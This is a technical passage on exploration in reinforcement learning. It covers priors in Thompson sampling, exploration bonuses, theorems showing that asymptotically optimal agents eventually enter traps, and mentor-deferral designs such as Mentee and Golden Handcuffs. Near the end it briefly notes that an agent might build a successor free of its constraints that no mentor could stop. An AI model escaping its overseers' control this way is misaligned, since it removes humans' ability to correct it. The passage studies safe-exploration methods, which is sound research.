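| Setting | Thompson sampling | Nearly greedy, with the prior | Nearly greedy, without the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 arms, noisy prior | 123 | 588 | 721 |
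| 2,000 arms, accurate prior | 908 | 77 | about 2,000 |
| 2,000 arms, noisy prior | 1,166 | 174 | about 2,000 |

With 20 arms, Thompson sampling corrects the noisy prior more reliably than the nearly greedy agent does. With 2,000 arms, even the noisy prior ranks some excellent arms near the top, and the nearly greedy agent settles on them quickly while Thompson sampling keeps trying others. Thompson sampling with an uninformative prior starts without any such ranking, and its regret with 2,000 arms is 2,148.

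Overman and Bayati also explain why a uniform prior is a poor choice for a fully greedy agent. Under this prior, every untried arm has an expected success rate of 1/2. After one success, an arm's estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent stays with it as long as its successes outnumber its failures. If the arm's true success rate is 0.6, there is a 1/3 chance that the agent never switches, even if hundreds of better arms are available.

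They therefore start every arm at 0.9, with a weight of one observation. A failure lowers an arm's estimate to 0.45, and the agent moves on to an untried arm. This optimistic prior clearly helped with 2,000 arms, but at intermediate numbers of arms the agent spent too long trying bad ones.

### Near-Bayesian exploration in Markov decision processes

Computing the Bayes-optimal policy for an unknown Markov decision process is usually infeasible, because the agent would have to plan for every way its beliefs might change. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, replace this calculation with a simple bonus. Their agent plans as if its current estimates of the transition probabilities were correct and would never change, but adds to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ the amount

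$$\frac{\beta}{1+n(s,a)}.$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, plus the number of imaginary observations its prior is equivalent to. The constant $\beta$ scales the bonus.

The agent plans $H$ steps ahead. With $\beta = 2H^2$, Kolter and Ng prove that its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal value for its current beliefs at all but a limited number of steps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this number is at most of the order

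$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|S|\,|A|}{\delta},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions.

A stricter standard, PAC-MDP (for "probably approximately correct"), compares the agent with the best policy for the true process and requires a similar bound for every process. A related algorithm by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman meets it with a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks much more slowly than $1/n$. After 10,000 observations, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01, while $1/n$ is 0.0001.

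The two standards require different bonuses because a Bayes-optimal agent explores only for what it expects to learn within its horizon. Suppose it has seen an action lead to each of two states 50 times in 100 trials. One more observation will change each estimated probability by only about 0.005, so the agent expects little benefit from another trial. The estimates may still be wrong by much more, typically about 0.05. As the number of trials $n$ grows, the change from one more observation shrinks as $1/n$ and the typical error as $1/\sqrt{n}$. To match the Bayes-optimal agent, a bonus only has to cover the benefit of further learning, but a guarantee for every process requires it to cover the possible error.

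Kolter and Ng also prove that an agent cannot meet the stricter PAC-MDP standard if its bonus shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their example, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4, and the other always gives a slightly smaller, known reward. For a bonus of $1/n$, this known reward can be about 0.70. After about 22 pulls, there is a probability of at least 0.15 that the first arm's average plus its bonus is below 0.70. If so, the agent switches to the known arm and never switches back, because the known arm's estimate never changes. A Bayes-optimal agent's learning can be incomplete in the same way, and Kolter and Ng conclude that Bayesian exploration itself does not meet the PAC-MDP standard.

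The permanent loss may be small. With $H = 6$, the theorem's choice of $\beta$ is 72, and the same construction then gives a loss of less than 0.001 per step. Kolter and Ng found that such a large bonus makes the agent explore far too much in practice. In a chain of five states, they got the best results with $\beta = 2.5$, and their agent collected more reward over 5,000 steps than the agent with the slower-shrinking bonus. *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions* (2012) later obtained tighter bounds by making the agent optimistic about where its actions lead instead of adding a bonus.

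The chain experiment also tested different priors. A very weak prior did little harm, but a strong uniform prior lowered performance. The strong prior had the weight of 25 observations and treated all five states as equally likely results of every action, although each action can lead to at most two. Such a prior misleads the agent about the process and also shrinks the bonus that would make it test its beliefs. With $\beta = 2.5$, the initial bonus falls from about 2.5 under the weak prior to about 0.1 under the strong one. A uniform prior is therefore uninformative only if it also has little weight compared with the data.

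### What changes in general environments

In problems with few unknown quantities, the choice of prior often has little effect once the agent explores enough. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) reports almost identical regret curves for a range of prior means and variances. The Gaussian results show that the prior can matter even in small problems, but in the Gaussian case, a prior with more weight on large variances, or a floor on the estimated variance, restores the logarithmic guarantee.

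These repairs work only if the agent can return to the arm it has neglected. In a bandit, a bad prior delays a Thompson sampler, but the reward from that arm is still available later. If the arm were available only at the start, or if the wrong arm led into a trap, a long run on the wrong arm would be as bad as never exploring.

Kolter and Ng's bonus also requires the agent to visit the same state many times. In a general environment no history occurs twice, so every count would stay at zero or one. A prior that gives the truth little weight can still lead to good actions, but only if similar hypotheses recommend similar actions. For any computable environment, there are other computable environments that agree with it for a million steps and then reward the opposite actions. Good results with a uniform prior over success rates are therefore weak evidence that a broad prior over programs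 will do well.

Exploring more can be dangerous, even in a Markov decision process. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) tests agents in Hunt the Wumpus, a cave game with deadly squares, where too much exploration can kill the agent permanently. A bonus that depends only on counts is as large for an untried move that is probably deadly under the prior as for one that is probably safe. The paper instead bases its bonus on the uncertainty remaining in the posterior, so an agent whose prior already identifies a danger has less reason to test it.

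## What asymptotic optimality costs in dangerous environments

An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep checking whether actions it has neglected are better than the ones it prefers. If one of these actions leads into a trap, the agent can lose all its later reward by trying it once.

### A button that works only once

Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The agent can also press a button, which gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.01 and a reward of 0 forever otherwise. After the press, the agent's actions no longer affect its reward.

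Pressing the button has an expected value of 0.01, so a Bayes-optimal agent never presses it. In the earlier bandit with arms A and B, an agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ tried arm B at any prior probability above 0.0099, because it could return to A after one bad pull. Pressing the button is irreversible, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 0.5, whatever the discount factor.

Until an agent presses the button, its experience is the same whether the button is good or bad, so its probability of ever pressing is also the same. If that probability were below 1, an agent with a good button might take the safe action forever, and its gap would settle at 0.5. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in both cases must therefore press with probability 1, even if the button is bad.

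When the agent presses, its expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.01. On average, 99 out of 100 such agents are trapped. They still count as asymptotically optimal, because no policy can earn anything in the trap. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues object to this standard because a robotic vehicle cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

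The agent would have to press even if the chance of a good button were one in a billion. The exploring agents differ only in how long they wait. An optimistic agent presses at the first step, because a good button would give the most reward. With the 1 per cent prior, Thompson sampling draws the hypothesis that the button is good in one period out of 100 on average. If Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, has two actions and acts at random in one step out of 1,000, it presses after about 2,000 steps on average, unless it chooses to press earlier.

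### How delay hides the loss

A designer can make the loss look small by postponing it. The agent follows the Bayes-optimal policy for $k$ steps and then switches to an exploring policy, such as Thompson sampling, whose guarantee holds from any history. The combined policy keeps the guarantee because the guarantee concerns only the limit.

Because the combined policy agrees with the Bayes-optimal one for $k$ steps, its initial value in the mixture is lower by at most $\Gamma_{k+1}/\Gamma_1$. If the agent presses the button right after the switch, its initial value under geometric discounting is

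$$0.5\,(1-\gamma^k) + 0.01\,\gamma^k = 0.5 - 0.49\,\gamma^k.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives:

| Safe steps before the press | Expected value at the first step | Expected value when the agent presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 459 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.49998 | 0.01 |

Delaying the press by 459 steps brings the agent's initial value within 0.005 of the Bayes-optimal value, but the agent still gives up 0.49 at step 460. There is no best delay, because each additional safe step raises the initial value. An agent that never pressed would reach 0.5, but it would no longer be asymptotically optimal.

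Randomizing can keep the expected loss small before every choice. Suppose the agent presses with a probability of one in a million at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected value before each choice is only about 0.00005 below that of never pressing, because it is unlikely to press within its effective horizon. It still presses eventually with probability 1, after a million steps on average, and pressing has a value of 0.01 instead of 0.5. An asymptotically optimal agent can therefore come close to the Bayes-optimal value at the start, or before every choice if it randomizes, but it cannot take a nearly Bayes-optimal action at every step.

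### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

Cohen and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2020 and revised the paper in 2021. The result applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. Its one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, is that with probability 1 the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to 1.

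An event can be anything that may happen over the agent's lifetime, such as its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if some situation that a program can recognize keeps recurring, and some computable plan of fixed length, started in that situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

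By the theorem, if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. When the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call these two outcomes "destroyed" and "incapacitated". They reason that an advanced agent in the real world with no means left of destroying itself must have lost most of its ability to act. For example, even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction, as staff at mental hospitals know. They prove a similar theorem for weak asymptotic optimality, about situations that take up a positive share of the agent's time in the long run.

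The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a robot keeps returning to the top of a staircase, has jumped five times without harm, and never jumps again. Some computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth jump, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The robot never makes that jump, so its experience fits both environments equally well. In the second environment, the robot could get a value of 1 by jumping whenever it stands at the top of the stairs, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays clearly below 1. The gap between these values therefore does not go to zero, so the robot is not strongly asymptotically optimal. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot must jump a sixth time and, by the same argument, a seventh.

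Cohen and colleagues extend this argument from single actions to plans of any length. If the agent kept starting a plan but completed it only finitely often, it would stop one step short of a possible heaven infinitely often. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot, the robot has at most a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 jumps, at most a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459, and no chance of surviving infinitely many.

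Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than time, fall into traps. Kosoy (2019) notes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that such an algorithm, if designed for a sufficiently general class of environments, eventually enters every trap it encounters. Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker demand, which requires only that the agent do as well as it can from its current position. Leike had stated the same dilemma informally, in wording Toby Ord suggested: an agent either falls into a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal.

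### How much the theorem assumes

The No Heaven assumption is fairly weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an environment that gives a reward of 0.5 on every hundredth step and 1 on all others satisfies it, because the value never exceeds about 0.997. Any environment whose rewards never exceed 0.99 also satisfies it. The assumption fails only if rewards can stay almost perfect over entire effective horizons. An agent promised such rewards could stop exploring, but Cohen and colleagues point out that making this promise would amount to freezing the agent's policy. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without the assumption.

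The condition about access is more restrictive. The theorem does not cover a danger that arises only once, because the situation has to recur. Harmless changes can also count as incapacitation. If someone puts a gate at the top of the stairs, destruction by jumping becomes inaccessible, although the robot has lost very little. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to real incapacity.

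The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to meet the danger. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores in increasingly rare bursts, so it may take an astronomically long time to try a particular sequence of actions, and a designer may switch it off long before then. But asymptotic optimality puts no limit on how long the agent takes to find a better policy either, so an agent that runs too briefly to meet the danger may also run too briefly to find that policy.

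In a comment on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a forum post by one of the theorem's authors, a reader objects to the theorem's class of environments. The reader argues that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they can do well without such exhaustive exploration. The author replies that people are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force an agent either to forgo knowledge or to destroy itself.

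The objection does weaken the theorem's practical force. The proof relies on environments in which an action that has failed a thousand times succeeds the next time, and an agent that excludes them does not have to keep repeating its tests. But the button example needs only two environments, and neither changes over time. Narrowing the class of environments can spare the agent from pressing a second button of a kind it has already tested, but the agent still has to press the first one.

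### Whether Bayesian caution is enough

As a boy, one of the theorem's authors wondered whether people could fly by leaping from somewhere high enough. He thought this unlikely and never tried, but the open question troubled him because he might be missing a great opportunity. A Bayes-optimal agent with similar beliefs would not jump either. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues regard AIXI's tendency to stop exploring as reasonable.

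Another reader of the forum post asks why the paper does not simply recommend Bayes-optimality. The author answers that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal under some universal prior, so one can infer little from Bayes-optimality alone about how much an agent will explore. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) likewise note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or heads into them. In the button example, an agent never presses the button if it assigns a probability of 0.01 to the button being good, but presses at once if it assigns 0.6. If the button is bad, the agent that pressed falls into the trap at the first step, earlier than most asymptotically optimal agents would.

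A Bayes-optimal agent may also stop exploring where there is no danger. For example, the agent that never tries arm B can miss half the available reward forever, although trying it once would risk only a single reward of 0.5.

### Ruling out disasters before being optimistic

Sunehag and Hutter describe an agent that is pessimistic first, ruling out every action that would lead to disaster in at least one environment in its class. It then chooses optimistically among the remaining actions.

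Suppose the agent can take the safe action, which pays 0.5, press the button, or pull an arm that pays either 0 every time or 1 every time. The agent never presses the button, because it is bad in some environment of the class. It still tries the arm, because it can stop after one pull and so risks losing only 0.5. The usual bounds for optimistic agents then apply, but only relative to policies that also never press the button. If the button is good and the arm is bad, the agent earns 0.5 per step forever when it could have earned 1.

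In the heaven-and-hell pair, each first action leads to disaster in one of the two environments. The pessimistic agent therefore rules out both actions, and Sunehag and Hutter conclude that it would have to consider both anyway. The same happens in the class of all computable environments, which contains a disaster for every action. The method helps only if the designer has left most imaginable disasters out of the class, which requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a prior.

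Sunehag and Hutter warn that an agent can make all its later behaviour optimal by destroying itself. They therefore want error bounds to come with a separate requirement that the agent act rationally.

### Mentee: leaving exploration to a mentor

A different approach is to have someone the designer trusts explore on the agent's behalf. The forum post sums this up as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." Cohen and colleagues' paper presents an agent of this kind, called Mentee. Its mentor can be a human or an existing agent that is safe but not especially good at the task.

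Mentee has a prior over environments and another over the policies its mentor might be following. It normally takes the Bayes-optimal action, but at each step it may let the mentor choose instead. It does so more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor over the next few steps. The formula resembles the one for Inq, but Inq seeks out the most informative actions itself, while Mentee learns only from whatever the mentor decides to do.

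If the effective horizon is bounded and both priors have finite entropy, the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero with probability 1. Also with probability 1,

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V_\mu^{\text{Mentee}}(h_{<t}) - V_\mu^{\text{mentor}}(h_{<t})\right] \ge 0,$$

which means that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee may do better, because it uses what it has learned to maximize reward and does not just imitate the mentor.

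Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10 by 10 grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in 6.7 per cent of its steps.

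The agents' prior, which gave each cell an equal chance of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, helps to explain the result. Under this prior, an unknown cell has at least a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which loses the agent 30 per step for ever, while a dispenser yields only 0.75 per step on average. A Bayes-optimal agent therefore has good reason to stay on cells that the mentor has shown to be safe. The experiment did not include a Bayes-optimal agent without a mentor, so it does not show how much of Mentee's advantage over the exploring agents came from the mentor and how much from not exploring on its own.

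Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. Cohen and colleagues warn that the agent may still destroy itself while exploiting what it believes. Suppose its prior assigns a probability of 0.6 to the button being good. Mentee will then press the button the first time it acts for itself, unless the mentor has already pressed it. Watching the mentor avoid the button a thousand times doesn't change this, because Mentee treats the mentor's choices as evidence about the mentor's policy and not about the button. If the button is bad, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor couldn't earn anything from inside the trap either.

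### Agents that defer when a situation is new

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent addresses this weakness. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$. The agent learns that familiar situations give good rewards, but it cannot rule out that something entirely new will bring $-L$ forever, so it has much more to lose from novelty than to gain. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

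In the button example, suppose again that the agent gives the good button a probability of 0.6, but now with $L = 99$ and a 0.2 per cent chance that pressing leads to −99 for ever. Pressing then has a value of

$$0.998 \times 0.6 - 0.002 \times 99 \approx 0.40,$$

which is less than 0.5, so the agent does not press.

The safety theorem covers any event that a program can recognize from the history so far. If the shortest such program has $K$ bits and $L$ is at least $2^{K+C}$ for a certain constant $C$, the agent never causes the event on its own initiative before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the program therefore doubles the required $L$. $C$ depends on the universal machine, so the designer's choice of machine still matters.

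The agent also sometimes follows a randomly chosen mentor so that it can match the best of them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the number of the first $T$ steps at which the agent is more than $\varepsilon$ behind the best mentor grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\varepsilon}$. This comparison excludes mentors that the agent chooses with only negligible probability. The share of time it spends following mentors falls slowly to zero. With their settings and $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor still chooses about 70 per cent of the actions around step 1 million and about 25 per cent around step 1 billion.

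Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent avoids harmless and beneficial novelties as well as dangerous ones. It may never achieve anything that requires going beyond what the mentors can do. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

The guarantees for Mentee and the Golden Handcuffs agent compare performance from the agent's current position. Kosoy instead compares the agent with an optimal policy from the start, in Markov decision processes with finitely many states and hypotheses. This requires more of the advisor, who must never take an action that leads into a trap and must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state. Such an advisor never presses a bad button but sometimes presses a good one. An agent that lets the advisor decide can therefore benefit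 from good buttons without risking bad ones.

Kosoy's bound on regret, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is proportional to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$. To halve the bound, the agent needs an effective horizon about 16 times as long, over which it delegates about twice as often.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* also compares agent and mentor from the same starting state, but it allows infinitely many states. Its agent asks for help when the current state is unlike those it has seen, and assumes that what it learned in one state roughly applies to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues prove that both its regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, which answers a question that *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) left open. If $n$ numbers describe a state, the bound on regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With $n = 10$ and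 a million steps, the bound is about 530,000, ignoring constant factors, so a guarantee of sublinear regret can allow a large loss per step for a very long time.

### Why the conflict disappears if mistakes are recoverable

According to Plaut and colleagues, the most common way to avoid the whole problem is to assume that the agent can recover from any error. Leike gives a precise version of this assumption. An environment $\mu$ is recoverable if

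$$\sup_\pi\left|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi_\mu^*}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi}\!\left[V_\mu^*(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0 \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The first expectation is the value still attainable after following the optimal policy $\pi_\mu^*$ until step $t$. The second is the value still attainable after following another policy $\pi$, however bad, until then. The environment with a good button is recoverable because an agent that has not pressed it can do so at any time, but the one with a bad button is not recoverable because pressing it permanently reduces the attainable value from 0.5 to 0.

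Leike proves that a policy has sublinear regret in a recoverable environment if it is asymptotically optimal in mean there. The result requires positive discount weights that never increase and an effective horizon that grows more slowly than time. Recoverability means that the best value the agent can still attain late on is almost what it would have been if the agent had acted optimally from the start. Asymptotic optimality means that the agent eventually comes close to obtaining that value. Over long periods, it therefore earns almost as much per step as an agent that knew the environment from the beginning.

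Without recoverability, even the optimal discounted policy can have linear regret. Suppose one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while another gives 1 once and then leaves the agent with 0.1 per step for ever. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the second action has a value of 0.55, so the optimal policy takes it. After 1,000 steps, this policy has collected about 400 less reward than one that waited until the last step to take the reward of 1.

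The assumption is especially hard to satisfy under geometric discounting. Suppose the agent can undo any mistake, but doing so takes ten steps without reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent always loses 65 per cent of the remaining value over those ten steps, so the environment isn't recoverable in Leike's sense. With the weights $\gamma_t = e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, whose horizon grows, the loss is 39 per cent at step 100 but only 0.5 per cent at step 1,000,000.

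In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can reach every state from every other, so there are no permanent traps. Bayes-optimality and asymptotic optimality can then agree, as a reversible version of the button shows. Suppose a bad button gives a reward of 0 for only 100 steps and then returns the agent to the safe action, and the chance of a good button is still 1 per cent. With the weights $1/(t(t+1))$, pressing is better than never pressing from about step 9,800 on, and the best time to press is around step 19,650. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore presses too, and loses 50 in reward if the button is bad.

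With geometric discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, the 100 lost steps always account for 63 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so the Bayes-optimal agent never presses the button, even though pressing it cannot do lasting harm. This is why Hutter's theorem on ergodic processes also requires a growing horizon.

Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption of ergodicity to the way parents protect children. For years, parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic and safe to explore, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Meanwhile, the child should learn enough to judge which unknown risks are too dangerous to test once nobody is there to keep mistakes reversible.
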